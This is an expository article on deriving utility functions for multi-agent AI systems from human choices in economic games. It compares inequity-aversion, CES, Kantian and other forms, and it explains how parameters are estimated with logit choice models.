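# Deriving utility functions for multi-agent AI from human preference data, and testing whether they match what people value

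## What it means to build human preferences into interacting agents

A multi-agent system is a set of artificial agents whose results depend on one another's actions, and often on people's actions too. The agents may be programs that bid in online auctions, schedulers that plan the deicing of aircraft, or robots that fetch goods in a warehouse. To choose between actions, each agent needs a way to rank outcomes, which its designer has to supply. Designers have usually made agents self-interested, so that each ranks outcomes by how much it gets for itself. Since the 2000s, some researchers have instead estimated from data how people rank outcomes, expressed this as a mathematical function, and made that function part of the system.

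A payoff is the money, points or goods that an agent or person receives, not counting any concern for others. A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For a purely selfish agent the two are the same, and game theorists often use the words interchangeably. They differ for someone who would rather have 5 dollars when a friend also has 5 than have 6 dollars when the friend has nothing. A utility function is "fitted" when someone has estimated its form or parameters from recorded human choices, judgements or behaviour.

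### Two games and how people play them

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money with a responder. If the responder accepts, each gets the suggested amount; otherwise, both get nothing. They play once and cannot talk beforehand. If both care only about their own payoff, the responder accepts any positive amount, because even one cent is better than nothing. The proposer anticipates this and offers one cent. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

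Hardly anyone plays this way. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers, all with real money at stake. Proposers offered 40.4 percent of the sum on average, and responders turned down 16.2 percent of the offers. One group in Peru offered 26 percent on average and one in Japan 51 percent. Larger sums made rejection rarer and lowered the offered share slightly, by less than six percentage points between the smallest stake and the largest. Experienced players offered less. Asking responders to name in advance the lowest offer they would take made them less willing to accept and led proposers to offer more. The pool of players was narrow, with 28 of the 75 results coming from the United States and nearly two-thirds from groups made up mainly of economics or business students.

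*Social preferences across different populations* reports that most proposers offer an equal split. Given the mean, the others therefore offer roughly 30 percent or less on average. Most responders reject offers of 20 percent or below.

A proposer in the ultimatum game may offer 40 percent out of fear of refusal rather than generosity. Responders accept an offer of 2 dollars out of 10 less than half the time, so it earns the proposer under 4 dollars on average. The vast majority accept an even split, which earns the proposer close to 5. A perfectly selfish proposer who knew this would therefore offer far more than a cent. Rejections are harder to explain by self-interest, because the responder moves last, gives up real money and, in a single round with a stranger, gets nothing in return except the proposer's loss.

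The public goods game involves a group. Each of n players receives an amount C and decides, at the same time as the others, how much of it to put into a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool by a factor r, larger than 1 but smaller than n, and divides the result equally. A player who contributes gᵢ ends with

C − gᵢ + (r/n)(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

Each dollar contributed returns r/n dollars to the contributor, which is less than one, and r dollars to the group, which is more than one. With four players who have 10 dollars each and r = 3, each ends with 30 dollars if all contribute everything. If one player instead contributes nothing, that player ends with 32.50 and the others with 22.50. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 10, which is the equilibrium.

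A social dilemma is a situation in which each participant gains by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone does. De Jong and Tuyls (2010), in *Human-inspired computational fairness*, count the ultimatum game as a social dilemma, though they note that some researchers do not. The game fits the definition more loosely, since no money is wasted when the responder accepts a one-cent offer.

Players of the public goods game typically start out fairly cooperative, then contribute less as the rounds go by. De Jong and Tuyls attribute the decline to players noticing that those who gave less earned more. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the economist James Andreoni found in 1988 that cooperation resumed when the game restarted. When players can pay a small amount to reduce another player's earnings by a larger amount, they often do, and contributions stay high. A selfish player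 would leave the punishing to others, since it costs the punisher money and benefits the whole group.

Later evidence has not supported the prediction that people are purely selfish. Fehr and Charness (2025) conclude in their literature review, *Social Preferences*, that a large majority of individuals have some form of social preferences, meaning they care about what others receive as well as their own payoff.

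### Why designers cared

An agent that assumes people are selfish when it bargains with them will offer them next to nothing. They will refuse, and the agent will earn nothing instead of nearly the whole amount it had calculated. De Jong and Tuyls extend the point to services such as scheduling, where customers who find their treatment unfair can take their business elsewhere, even if a model of rational customers implies that they should accept it.

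*Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, an abstract of de Jong's doctoral thesis, gives two reasons why selfish play fails. One is refusal, and the other is that the task may need cooperation to yield a decent payoff. The second reason can apply even when no people are involved. Programs that share bandwidth, memory or processor time are in much the same position as players of the public goods game.

The traveller's dilemma is another, rather extreme case. Two travellers separately state the value of their lost luggage. Both receive the lower figure, with 2 dollars added for whoever stated it and 2 subtracted for the other. Each traveller gains by claiming a dollar less than the other, so selfish reasoning leads both to claim only 2 dollars. *Fairness in multi-agent systems*, a survey of the field by de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck, reports that people who may claim up to 100 dollars usually claim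 close to that amount and collect 90 or more.

These failures need different remedies. If people can refuse a deal, the agent needs to know something about people in particular. Any arrangement that gets agents to cooperate will do when only machines interact, and human fairness is just one possible source of ideas.

### Borrowing a principle and using the function itself

The earlier work started from the idea of fairness. *Social Agents Playing a Periodical Policy* (Nowé, Parent and Verbeeck, 2001) studied games in which agents compete but the system performs only as well as its worst-performing member. An equilibrium in such a game is often unfair to someone. Suppose two programs each need a processor, one processor is fast and the other slow, and sharing the fast one would be worse for both programs than using the slow one alone. There are then two equilibria, and in each, one program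 gets the fast processor and the other gets the slow one. If the agents settle on either equilibrium, one of them always does worse. The paper proposed that agents learn to take turns, switching between the equilibria so that their payoffs even out over time.

Verbeeck, Parent and Nowé (2002), in *Homo Egualis Reinforcement Learning Agents for Load Balancing*, applied the idea to load balancing, which means spreading computing jobs over processors. "Homo egualis" is a model of a person with inequity aversion, meaning a dislike of unequal payoffs. Jobs in their simulation arrived at random and the results came back with a delay, which makes it hard for an agent to tell what its own choice achieved. The agents still found a turn-taking policy, and only occasionally had to send each other their performance. With small jobs they needed no messages. Verbeeck, Nowé, Parent and colleagues (2007),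 in *Exploring selfish reinforcement learning in repeated games with stochastic rewards*, added an experiment on balancing the load of real parallel programs.

No person accepts or rejects anything in these systems. The designers borrowed a principle, roughly "even out the payoffs", and judged success by engineering criteria. The processors would run no worse if people disliked inequality only half as much as economists think.

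De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008) contrast this approach with their own in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*. They build the human utility function directly into the agents. A formula from behavioural economics converts each agent's payoff into a utility, and the agent learns from that utility. De Jong and Tuyls later described the aim as using behavioural models "as literally as possible".

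Using a human utility function directly in an agent requires more evidence than borrowing a general principle. A principle such as "dislike inequality" gives a proposer a reason to lean towards an even split, but it doesn't predict whether a stranger will accept 25 percent. A function with numerical parameters does, because it implies an acceptance threshold, the smallest share a person or agent will accept rather than reject the deal. If that threshold is wrong, the agent loses deals or gives away money. The function's form, its parameters and the people whose choices supplied them therefore all matter.

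### Three uses of a fitted function

A designer can build a fitted utility function into a system as an agent's own goal, as the agent's model of the people it deals with, or as the objective of a central rule that allocates things among people. They may use the same formula for all three purposes.

If a proposer agent has the function as its goal, the responder's payoff affects how the agent itself ranks outcomes. If the function gives that payoff enough weight, the agent will share equally even with a responder who cannot refuse.

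If the utility function only models the responder, the agent can stay as selfish as before and use the function to predict which offers the responder will accept. De Jong and Tuyls point out that the best offer then depends entirely on the responder's acceptance threshold, which the proposer may not know. An even split is safe but usually not the most profitable offer, since many who would accept half would also accept 30 percent. So a better model of people does not by itself make an agent treat them better, and it may let the agent make offers closer to the lowest they would accept.

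In the 2008 agents, the utility function plays both roles. It shapes the preferences the proposer learns and determines when the responder rejects an offer. This is convenient in a simulation, but it makes it easy to overlook that evidence for one role is not necessarily evidence for the other.

A central rule replaces bargaining by taking everyone's utilities as input and picking an allocation, usually the one with the highest average utility, sometimes the one that is best for whoever is worst off. Such a rule has to put different people's utilities on one scale, which an agent with a model of a single customer never has to do. De Jong and Tuyls also object on practical grounds that finding the best allocation can take too much computation in a large system, and that some agents may come from other designers and ignore the rule.

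A small survey in de Jong and colleagues' review suggests that people may not want average utility maximised. The researchers asked 50 faculty members and students to place a robot on the line between two pickup points, A and B, so that all customers would be satisfied. Sixty percent of customers would order the item at A and 40 percent the item at B. Parking the robot at A gives the shortest average wait, while parking it at the midpoint gives the worse-served group the shortest wait. Forty-five of the 50 respondents put it somewhere between those two positions, which is not optimal under either of these common objectives or any other standard one. With the pickup points ten metres apart, as in de Jong's drawing of the shop, the most frequent choice was three metres from A. Compared with parking at A, this raises the robot's average trip to the item from 4 metres to 4.6 but cuts the trip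 for the less popular item from ten metres to seven.

### Three things the function might match

"Matching human preferences" can mean matching what people do, what they expect of others, or what they approve of on reflection. Papers in this area do not always distinguish between these meanings. De Jong and colleagues aim to align their agents with human expectations, but they check them against solutions calculated from an economic model that fits how people play. This check gives indirect evidence about people's behaviour rather than their expectations.

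People can behave differently from how others expect, even in simple money-sharing games. In an experiment with German and Egyptian participants, men in Egypt gave significantly more than the Germans expected of them. A utility function fitted to the men's choices would have described those choices accurately, but an agent acting on it would still have given more than the Germans expected.

In the public goods game, what people do differs from what they approve of. They drift towards contributing nothing, but they also pay to punish those who contribute nothing. An agent that copied the drift would behave much like a human and would annoy the humans it played with. Rejected offers raise a similar problem. Someone who wants to predict responders should include the 16 percent of offers that they turn down, but the owner of a purchasing agent might well not want it to reject roughly one deal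 in six at the owner's expense.

What people do, including their lapses and spite, therefore seems the right target for an agent's model of them. For an agent's own goal, or for a central rule, what people expect and approve of is a better target, though it is harder to measure. The robot survey comes closer to measuring approval than a bargaining experiment does, because its respondents judged other people's satisfaction. But nobody showed them how much their choice increased the average waiting time and asked whether they stood by it.

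A designer first chooses the form of the utility function, which determines what concerns for others it can express. The designer then collects choices from real people and uses them to estimate the function's parameters. When an interaction runs over many steps and single choices are not enough, the designer has to infer the function from longer stretches of behaviour or from comparisons between them. The function is then built into agents that either learn by trial and error or are based on language models. If the people concerned disagree, someone has to decide how to combine their preferences. Testing comes last and requires two separate experiments. One tests whether the function predicts what people do in situations that were not used to fit it. The other tests whether agents that follow the function behave as people expect and approve.

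## Choosing the form of the utility function

Fitting a utility function to people's choices can identify only the motives that its formula includes. If the formula has no term for spite, the fit cannot identify spiteful people and will misattribute their behaviour to other causes.

### Inequity aversion

De Jong and colleagues took the formula for their agents from Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*. In a group of n people, person i with payoff xᵢ has the utility

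uᵢ = xᵢ − α/(n − 1) · Σ max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β/(n − 1) · Σ max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over everyone else. The first sum adds up how far i is behind those who have more, and the second how far i is ahead of those who have less. Economists often call α envy and β guilt, although this kind of guilt doesn't require anyone to have done wrong. Take the person who would rather have 5 dollars when a friend also has 5 than have 6 when the friend has nothing. The first outcome is worth 5 and the second 6 − 6β, so this person's β must be above one sixth.

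Fehr and Schmidt assumed that 0 ≤ β < 1 and α ≥ β. With β above 1, a person who is ahead of everyone would gain by throwing money away, since each lost dollar narrows every gap by a dollar. A negative β describes someone who enjoys being ahead. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022) report in their review of such models, *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, that Fehr and Schmidt believed such people exist but left them out for simplicity.

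Multiplying every payoff by 100 multiplies every utility by 100 and leaves the ranking of outcomes unchanged, so the formula cannot represent any effect of higher stakes. It also counts only the gaps between i and others. If the poorest of three people has 16 dollars out of 100, that person's utility is the same whether the others have 42 each or one has 68 and the other 16.

### The acceptance threshold

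Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game is offered a share s of the money, with s below a half. The proposer keeps 1 − s, which puts the responder behind by 1 − 2s. Accepting is therefore worth s − α(1 − 2s). Rejecting is worth 0. The responder accepts if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

However large α becomes, this threshold stays below one half.

De Jong and colleagues used an α of 0.6, which gives a threshold of about 27.3 percent. Two other published values, 0.467 and 0.16, give about 24.1 and 12.1 percent. An agent using the lowest value could offer 2 dollars out of 10, which responders refuse more often than not.

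The 0.16 is not strictly comparable with the other two because it comes from a model with a Kantian term, a weight on the payoff a person would get if the other party acted the same way. The threshold formula omits this term, which accounts for some of the behaviour that α would otherwise explain. Any single α also implies that responders refuse every offer below the threshold and accept every offer above it. A designer can reproduce the gradual rise in acceptance among real responders only by letting α vary between people or adding choice noise.

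De Jong and colleagues extended the ultimatum game to n players. All but the last take a portion of the sum R in turn, the last gets what is left, and anyone can reject the result. The worst-off player, with payoff x, is behind the others by a combined (R − x) − (n − 1)x = R − nx. Accepting is worth x − α(R − nx)/(n − 1), and this is at least zero when

x ≥ α/(nα + n − 1) · R.

With two players, this formula gives the earlier threshold, which is 55 percent of an equal share when α is 0.6. With three players and the same α, the worst-off player accepts as little as 15.8 percent of the sum, or about 47 percent of an equal share. With ten players, the minimum is 40 percent of an equal share. The formula therefore implies that people accept relatively worse treatment in larger groups, and a designer should check whether this is true before relying on it.

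The proposer's behaviour depends on β. A proposer who keeps a share x above one half is ahead by 2x − 1 and has the utility

x − β(2x − 1) = (1 − 2β)x + β.

Handing over a dollar costs the proposer one dollar but narrows the gap between the two players by two. If β is above 0.5, the factor 1 − 2β is negative, so keeping more lowers the proposer's utility and the best choice is an even split. If β is below 0.5, the proposer wants to keep as much as possible and offers exactly the responder's threshold. A proposer who knows the threshold would choose an offer between these two only if β were exactly 0.5.

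The 0.5 threshold for β applies only to two players. In a group of n, when the best-off player gives a dollar to someone poorer, the sum of the gaps between that player and the others falls by n dollars, so giving raises that player's utility only if β is above (n − 1)/n. An agent with a β of 0.6 that shares evenly with one partner would not voluntarily share with two.

### Shares, totals and the worst-off

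Ockenfels and Bolton (2000), in *ERC*, replaced the separate gaps with one number, a person's share of the total payoff. Their utility function depends on the payoff xᵢ and the share sᵢ. For a given share, more money is better. For a given payoff, utility is highest at an equal share, 1/n, and drops on either side. When nobody gets anything, everyone's share counts as 1/n. Many formulas meet these conditions, and a simple one is

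uᵢ = a·xᵢ − b·(sᵢ − 1/n)².

Only the first term grows with the sum of money, so a responder with this function accepts smaller shares of larger sums. This fits the finding that higher stakes make rejection rarer. But the function does not depend on how the rest of the money is divided. Someone who has 10 dollars out of 30 gets the same utility whether the other two have 10 each or one has 20 and the other nothing. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the second division lowers that person's utility by 5α + 5β.

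Some people accept more inequality if it raises the total, which neither of these forms handles well. The economists Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin used two weights on the other person's payoff, which for two people gives

uᵢ = (1 − ρ)xᵢ + ρxⱼ when i is ahead,

uᵢ = (1 − σ)xᵢ + σxⱼ when i is behind.

Setting ρ = β and σ = −α turns this into Fehr and Schmidt's formula. The difference is that σ may be positive, so that a person who is behind can still be glad when the richer one gains. For larger groups, Charness and Rabin combined a person's own payoff with the total and the lowest payoff:

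uᵢ = (1 − λ)xᵢ + λ[δ·min(x₁, …, xₙ) + (1 − δ)(x₁ + … + xₙ)].

Here λ is the weight on the group, and δ divides that weight between the worst-off member and the total.

Capraro and colleagues report that positive values of both ρ and σ were consistent with 97 percent of choices in Charness and Rabin's dictator games, where one person divides money and the other has no say. Inequity aversion was consistent with 75 percent and pure self-interest with 68 percent. But a responder with positive ρ and σ would never reject an offer in an ultimatum game, since both players get more from a deal than from none. Charness and Rabin's full model adds a reciprocity term, which could explain why real responders sometimes do reject offers.

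### Weighted sums and curves

Social value orientation comes from psychology and is the simplest of the forms:

uᵢ = w·xᵢ + v·xⱼ.

Researchers often express the two weights as an angle, with 0 degrees for a selfish person and 45 degrees for someone who weights both payoffs equally. A negative v describes a competitive or spiteful person. Because the formula is linear, a dictator who follows it keeps everything or gives everything away, unless the two weights are equal, when any split is equally good. The amounts that real dictators give cluster at nothing and at half of the money.

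A negative v allows for rejections in the ultimatum game, but the economist David Levine found that it doesn't also explain the offers. If responders were as spiteful as the observed rejections imply, proposers should offer substantially more than they do. He therefore let each person's weight on another depend on the other's altruism. The weight becomes (aᵢ + c·aⱼ)/(1 + c), where aᵢ and aⱼ are the two people's altruism and c, between 0 and 1, measures how much i responds to j's altruism. An agent using this version has to estimate the altruism of everyone it meets.

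The constant elasticity of substitution form, usually shortened to CES, adds a curve to the weighted sum:

uᵢ = (w·xᵢᵖ + (1 − w)·xⱼᵖ)^(1/p).

With p = 1, the function is an ordinary weighted average. As p falls, unequal payoffs become less attractive, and in the limit as p goes to minus infinity, only the smaller payoff counts. For example, if w is one half, payoffs of 9 and 1 are better than payoffs of 4 and 4 at p = 1, by 5 to 4, but the equal pair is better as p approaches 0, by 4 to 3. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022) gives this function to learning agents and describes 0 as the value of p at which an agent ignores inequality, although by the paper's own formula that value is 1.

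Unlike a linear utility function, CES can predict that a dictator shares part of the money. James Andreoni and John Miller fitted it to dictator games in which giving the other player one token cost the dictator between a quarter of a token and three tokens. About 43 percent of people followed a simpler rule. They kept everything, always equalized the payoffs, or gave only when giving raised the total payoff. The rest fell into three classes, with weights on their own payoff from 0.58 to 0.76 and values of the substitution parameter p from −0.35 to 0.67.

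CES cannot represent envy because another person's gain never lowers utility, so a responder who follows it never rejects an offer. It also fails when payoffs are negative, as they often are for agents that incur penalties. Wei and colleagues handle negative payoffs by applying the formula to gains and losses separately and subtracting the second result from the first. This works for p between 0 and 1, but when p is negative, a single zero among the inputs makes the formula's result zero. An agent that gets +10 while another gets −10 therefore has a utility of 0, as does an agent that gets +100 while another gets −1.

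### Terms that need more than the payoffs

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a function in which a person asks what would happen if the other party did the same. Let x(a, b) be the payoff from doing a when the other does b. Then

u(a, b) = (1 − κ)·x(a, b) + κ·x(a, a),

where κ is the Kantian weight, after Kant's principle of acting only in ways one could want everyone to act. In the public goods game with four players and a multiplier of 3, contributing a dollar returns 75 cents, a loss of 25 cents. If everyone contributed a dollar, each would get back 3 dollars, a gain of 2. A person with Kantian weight κ contributes if −0.25(1 − κ) + 2κ is positive, meaning that κ is above one ninth. A fairly small weight is thus enough for full cooperation, even from someone who cares nothing for what the others receive.

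To use this term, an agent needs the rules of the game as well as the payoffs of the outcome at hand. It also needs a definition of "doing the same." A responder cannot copy a proposer, so the designer has to imagine that a coin toss assigns the roles and evaluate a plan that covers both.

Another thing missing from the payoffs is who earned the money. The economist Alexander Cappelen and colleagues used the form

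uᵢ = g·xᵢ − (b/2)(xᵢ − pᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is what person i considers their own fair share, given everyone's effort and talent. Utility is highest at pᵢ + g/b, so people take their fair share plus a fixed extra amount. In an experiment where participants first produced the money, 43.4 percent acted as if effort should count but talent should not. Another 39.7 percent favoured equal shares, and 16.8 percent thought that people should keep what they had produced. This form is the natural candidate when agents divide the proceeds of joint work. With money that nobody earned, it reduces to inequity aversion.

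Capraro and colleagues argue that a utility function based only on payoffs is inadequate, because different wording or an option that few people use can change what people choose.

### A comparison of 526 forms

Most of these forms were first fitted to a few games chosen by the forms' inventors. One group of researchers has since compared 526 forms on the same set of choices (476 in an earlier version). They generated the forms by switching on and off features such as a weight on the other player's payoff, separate terms for envy and guilt, exponents, reference points and a concern for the worst-off.

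Seventy-three people played repeated dictator games with one another. In each game, a chooser picked one of two options, each giving points to both players, and the other player could not retaliate within the game. The four payoffs were random whole numbers from 1 to 5, so there were 625 possible games, including some where the chooser could pick the option that was worse for both players. Participants alternated between choosing and predicting the other's choice. In another experiment, 83 people predicted the choices of programmed players, but the researchers used it to test how people learn about others, not to rank the forms of the utility function.

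They ranked the forms by the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A difference of 10 points conventionally counts as decisive. The winner has seven parameters:

U(A) = v·(own gain)^g₁ + a·(other's gain)^g₂ − α·(amount behind)^g₃ − β·(amount ahead)^g₃.

The gains are differences between option A and the alternative, so they can be negative. The last two terms compare the two players' payoffs within option A. This form scored 17 points better than the next best. The score worsened by about 442 points without the weight on the other player's payoff, 233 with envy and guilt merged, 193 with one exponent throughout, and 135 with v fixed at 1.

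The researchers measured how much each form improved on random guessing, as a percentage of the improvement from using the form that suited each participant best. The best single form reached 95 percent, and the older forms did much worse.

| Form | Rank among 526 | Share of possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Constant elasticity of substitution | 255 | 41% |
| Charness and Rabin, two weights between 0 and 1 | 268 | 38% |
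| Social value orientation | 273 | 38% |
| Inequity aversion | 292 | 33% |
| Own, average and lowest payoff | 338 | 22% |
| Relative share | 454 | 0.1% |

The last score is hard to believe. With its inequality term set to zero, the relative-share form reduces to self-interest, which should predict the choices of people who care mostly about their own payoff far better than guessing. The low score may reflect how the researchers implemented or fitted the form.

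On average, choosers put a weight of 0.68 on their own payoff, 0.05 on the other's, 0.26 on being ahead (guilt) and 0.02 on being behind (envy). About 68 percent had more guilt than envy, the reverse of what Fehr and Schmidt assumed. The exponents averaged 0.83 for own gains, 1.34 for the other's gains and 1.38 for inequality, so the effect of a gap grew faster than its size. The researchers interpret guilt as conditional altruism, a willingness to help people who have less but not those who have more. Participants initially predicted that others would choose differently, with an implied envy of 0.20 and guilt of −0.04.

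Two of the headline results are less reliable than they look. The researchers conclude that people weight their own payoff about nine times as heavily as a stranger's. That figure is an average of ratios for the 30 people whose two weights were both positive, and a ratio becomes huge when the weight on the stranger's payoff is close to zero. On average, the same 30 people put 75.5 percent of their combined weight on themselves, which is closer to three to one. The paper also reports that a third of choosers put a negative weight on the other's payoff, whereas its earlier version gave 51 percent. Eleven percent put a negative weight on their own payoff. If the lower figure were right, removing both groups should have left at least 41 of the 73 people, but only 30 remained, which fits the higher figure.

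The data also have limits. All payoffs were positive, so the comparison provides little evidence about losses. Players could meet again, which gave them a strategic reason to be nice or nasty. They were apparently unpaid, since the researchers call for follow-up work with paid participants. Because nobody could reject anything, the results don't provide an acceptance threshold for bargaining.

### When one motive stands in for another

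The researchers' most useful point for designers is that when the formula omits a motive, the remaining parameters absorb its effect on the data. For example, without a separate weight on the other person's payoff, someone who enjoys hurting people looks just very competitive.

Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game refuses any offer below 27 percent. An inequity aversion model with an α of 0.6 fits this behavior, and a social value orientation model with a weight of −0.375 on the other player's payoff fits it equally well. Both models predict the same response to every offer, but the social value orientation model describes a spiteful person who would pay up to 37 cents to destroy a dollar belonging to someone poorer, while the inequity aversion model describes an envious person who would pay nothing to do so. A designer who fitted the spiteful version to ultimatum games and then used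 it as an agent's goal elsewhere could create an agent that pays to make poorer people worse off.

Adding terms does not always solve the problem. Consider a version of the winning form without exponents:

v·xᵢ + a·xⱼ − α·(amount behind) − β·(amount ahead).

When the utility function is purely linear, raising a and α by any amount t and lowering v and β by the same amount leaves the utility of every outcome unchanged. We therefore cannot distinguish the two versions from any set of choices between two people's payoffs. The researchers recognise this problem for a single comparison term and argue that splitting the term into envy and guilt removes it, but the split does not remove it in the linear form, and only the exponents make it possible to separate the four motives.

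The exponents are also the hardest parameters to estimate. The researchers simulated 73 choosers with known parameters, had each play 60 games, and fitted the seven-parameter form to the results. The correlation between true and estimated values was 0.86 for the weight on the other's payoff, 0.83 for self-interest, 0.71 for envy and 0.60 for guilt, but below 0.4 for the exponents on own gains and on inequality. Group averages were estimated more accurately in a second simulation, with almost no bias in average guilt. But that simulation assumed the seven-parameter form was correct, so it cannot test that assumption.

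The finding that guilt exceeds envy is therefore less secure than the averages suggest. To check it, the researchers compared two linear agents, one mainly envious and one mainly guilty. The guilty agent fitted better with high self-interest and low altruism, and the envious agent with low self-interest and high altruism. This trade-off follows from the algebra, since an envious linear agent makes the same choices as a guilty one with less altruism and more self-interest.

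### A short form or a flexible one

The situations the agent will face rule out some forms. If people can refuse its offers, the function must include a motive for refusal, such as envy or spite, which excludes CES and the purely benevolent version of Charness and Rabin's form. If payoffs can be negative, CES must be modified and relative shares are no longer meaningful. If stakes vary a lot, inequity aversion will not capture their effect.

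The choice among the remaining forms depends largely on what the function is for. For an agent's model of people, prediction matters most, and the large gap between the older forms and the best one is a good reason to use a flexible form, provided that there are enough choices to estimate the extra parameters. Sixty choices per person were not enough to estimate the exponents. The best five-parameter form, which uses one exponent for all terms, is a reasonable compromise. In the simulation it recovered guilt at 0.75 and the exponent at 0.73, but self-interest at only 0.46.

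When a utility function serves as an agent's own goal, a short form helps because the designer can work out by hand what the agent will do. With inequity aversion, for example, it is easy to check that a β of 0.6 means an even split between two players. The behavior of the seven-parameter form is harder to predict, especially outside the range of 1 to 5 points used to estimate it. At the average exponents, a gap of 100 points counts about 570 times as much as a gap of one point, while a gain of 100 points for oneself counts only about 45 times as much as a gain of one. An agent with those exponents might bargain normally over small sums but give away most of a large one.

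The winning form also scores an option relative to its alternative instead of giving each outcome its own number, which can produce inconsistent choices. For example, suppose a person weights their own gains one and a half times as heavily as the other person's, and ignore envy and guilt. With the average exponents, this person would accept four successive trades that each give them one point and take one from the other person, but would refuse the same four trades combined into one. This may describe people accurately, but if an agent has to choose among many options, its final choice could depend on the order in which they arrive.

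A sensible procedure is to fit a simple form and a flexible one to the same data, then compare the choices they produce in the situations the agent will meet. If the choices match, the simple form is good enough, and it is much easier to inspect. Where they differ, the designer can ask people next which option they prefer.

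## Collecting human choices and fitting the function to them

Proposers in the ultimatum game may offer an even split because they fear the other player will refuse less, so a designer who fits a utility function to offers alone will mistake some of that fear for kindness. Much of the work in collecting data is separating such motives.

### What to record

For *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, van Leeuwen and Alger (2023) had 136 people at Tilburg University each play 18 two-player games, six versions of each of three games, for points worth 17 euro cents each. In their ultimatum game, the proposer chooses between an even split of 50 points each and an uneven one, such as 85 and 15. If the responder refuses the uneven split, both get 10. In the trust game, the first player either ends the game with 30 points each or "invests", which leaves the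 decision to the second player. That player either shares, so that both get at least 50, or keeps most of the points. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, one player cooperates or defects, and the other sees this before choosing. Both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player who defects against a cooperator earns the most.

The payoffs have to vary because a single choice shows only that a parameter lies on one side of some value. For example, the second player in a trust game might choose between sharing, which pays both players 70, and keeping, which pays the second player 80 and the first 20. Under inequity aversion, the second player shares if 70 ≥ 80 − 60β, or β ≥ 1/6. Other payoffs give different thresholds. The table leaves out the Kantian term for simplicity.

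| Sharing pays each player | Keeping pays | β needed to share | Second players who shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 80 and 20 | 0.17 | 51% |
| 70 | 90 and 10 | 0.25 | 40% |
| 60 | 80 and 20 | 0.33 | 35% |
| 60 | 90 and 10 | 0.38 | 25% |
| 50 | 80 and 20 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 50 | 90 and 10 | 0.50 | 18% |

Sharing falls off roughly as the formula implies. Inequity aversion predicts the same behaviour in the two games that need a β of 0.5, yet 27 percent shared in one and 18 percent in the other. Choice noise can explain the difference, since a player who shares by mistake loses 30 points in one game and 40 in the other. The variation among the six ultimatum games is less useful because the uneven split always adds up to 100 points, so a proposer who is sure of acceptance needs a β of 0.5 to prefer the even split in every game.

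Every participant also stated what they would do at each point in the game, both as first player and as second, and a random draw then decided which role counted. With fixed roles, the researchers would not have learned which offers the proposers would refuse or whether the investors would share. However, answering in advance made responders stricter in the pooled ultimatum experiments. Uncertainty about one's role may also make people kinder, so Van Leeuwen and Alger think their design possibly gives an upper bound on the importance of social preferences.

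After each set of choices, participants estimated how many others would make each move. They were paid for their actions in one randomly selected game and for the accuracy of their estimates in another, which made it hard to hedge a risky move with a pessimistic estimate. In the harshest ultimatum game, proposing an 85 to 15 split earns the proposer 85 points if the responder accepts and 10 otherwise, while an even split guarantees 50. A selfish proposer would therefore choose the even split only if they thought the chance of acceptance was below 53 percent. Participants' average estimate was 72 percent, which gives the uneven offer an expected 64 points, yet 60 percent of them chose the even split. Some of them were no doubt more pessimistic than average, so the fit uses each person's own estimate.

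Data on players' beliefs and their choices in both roles also make it possible to estimate κ, the Kantian weight. Suppose a player would share if she moved second but expects the other player to keep the money. Her κ is 0.25, her β is 0.4 and she has no envy. If keeping pays the second mover 90 and the first mover 10, she won't invest when sharing pays 50 each, but she will when it pays 70 each. She doesn't expect to receive either amount, but the higher one raises the payoff she would get if both players acted as she does. Someone with the same expectation who cared only about the final division of the money would make the same first move in both games. Dictator games can't reveal this difference because the recipient makes no choice.

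### From utilities to probabilities

A utility function alone implies that people always choose the option with the highest utility, so a single exception would refute it. To fit the function, a researcher has to add a model of choice noise.

Van Leeuwen and Alger start with the utility of each complete plan x, such as "offer the even split, and refuse an uneven one":

u(x) = (1 − κ)·(expected payoff) − α·(expected amount behind) − β·(expected amount ahead) + κ·(expected payoff if both players follow x).

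The expectations use the player's stated beliefs and give each role a probability of one half. To each plan's utility they add an independent random error, and the person picks the plan with the highest total. If the errors follow a particular lopsided bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, the probability of choosing x takes a simple form known as logit:

P(x) = exp(u(x)/λ) / Σ exp(u(x′)/λ),

where the sum runs over all available plans. (λ now stands for noise, not for the weight on the group in Charness and Rabin's formula.) When there are only two options, this reduces to

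P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap/λ)),

where the gap is the difference in utility. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which many machine-learning researchers use for comparisons between pairs. As λ approaches zero, people always take the better option, and as it grows, they come closer to tossing a coin.

Maximum likelihood then searches for the parameters that make the recorded choices most probable. Suppose someone takes the better option when the gap is 10 points and the worse one when the gap is 5. With λ at 7.19, these choices have probabilities of 0.80 and 0.33, which multiply to 0.27. With λ at 3, the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.16 and the product is 0.15, so the higher noise level fits these two choices better. For a real participant, the computer adds the logarithms of the probabilities of all 18 chosen plans, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities but avoids tiny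 numbers. It adjusts α, β, κ and λ until the total stops rising. The search can get stuck on a peak that isn't the highest, so Van Leeuwen and Alger repeated it from at least 1,296 starting points per person. Before settling on the number of games and the payoffs, they had also simulated players with known parameters to see whether the method could recover those parameters.

### Estimates from 112 people

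Van Leeuwen and Alger pooled the choices as if one person had made them all, and estimated α at 0.16, β at 0.24, κ at 0.10 and noise at 7.19. The study has since appeared in a journal (van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024), and its data are public. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) have used the same kinds of games with language models in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*.

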